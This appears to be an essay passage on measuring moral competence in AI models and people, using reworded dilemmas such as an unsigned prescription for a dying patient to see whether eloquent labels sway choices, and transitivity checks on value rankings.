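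Researchers have tried parts of this approach. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, who added morally irrelevant emotional details to dilemmas and found that models' judgments could shift by more than 30 percent, even when the right answer was fairly clear. If a sad but irrelevant detail changes a model's judgment, the principle the model states has little influence on that judgment, however well the model states it.

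A researcher could apply the method to eloquence by writing the worse choice in more impressive language. In the invented test below, a dying patient is in pain on a Friday night, and her prescription lacks a signature. The options stay the same, but the impressive wording moves from one to the other.

| | Wait until Monday for the signature | Ring the doctor at home now |
|---|---|---|
| First version | "Uphold the integrity of established safeguards" | "Just phone him and get it sorted" |
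| Second version | "Leave it till he's back in" | "Vindicate the patient's dignity through immediate authorisation" |

Someone who chooses the phone call both times hasn't been swayed by the labels, but someone who switches with the wording has, and a vocabulary test would not detect this. The researcher needs a case in which nearly everybody accepts that one option is better, or the test will only measure agreement with the researcher. The labels also must not add new facts, and "established safeguards" comes close to doing so because it implies that skipping the signature could be dangerous. A third version with neutral wording would show which label was changing the answers.

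People could take this test as easily as models could, and it would be simple to score because it needs only the choices. But the choices don't show the motives behind them, and a person can choose the phone call because they hate paperwork. It would help to ask for a reason and then change the case to test that reason. If the person says that nobody should have to wait in pain for a form, the next patient could be one they have reason to dislike.

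Some researchers would judge a model by the pattern of its choices, without a human standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for one such condition, transitivity. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should put honesty above obedience. Fine writing can't make a circular ranking consistent. But a model that always puts obedience first would pass easily, so a test of structure also needs some judgment about which reasons are good.
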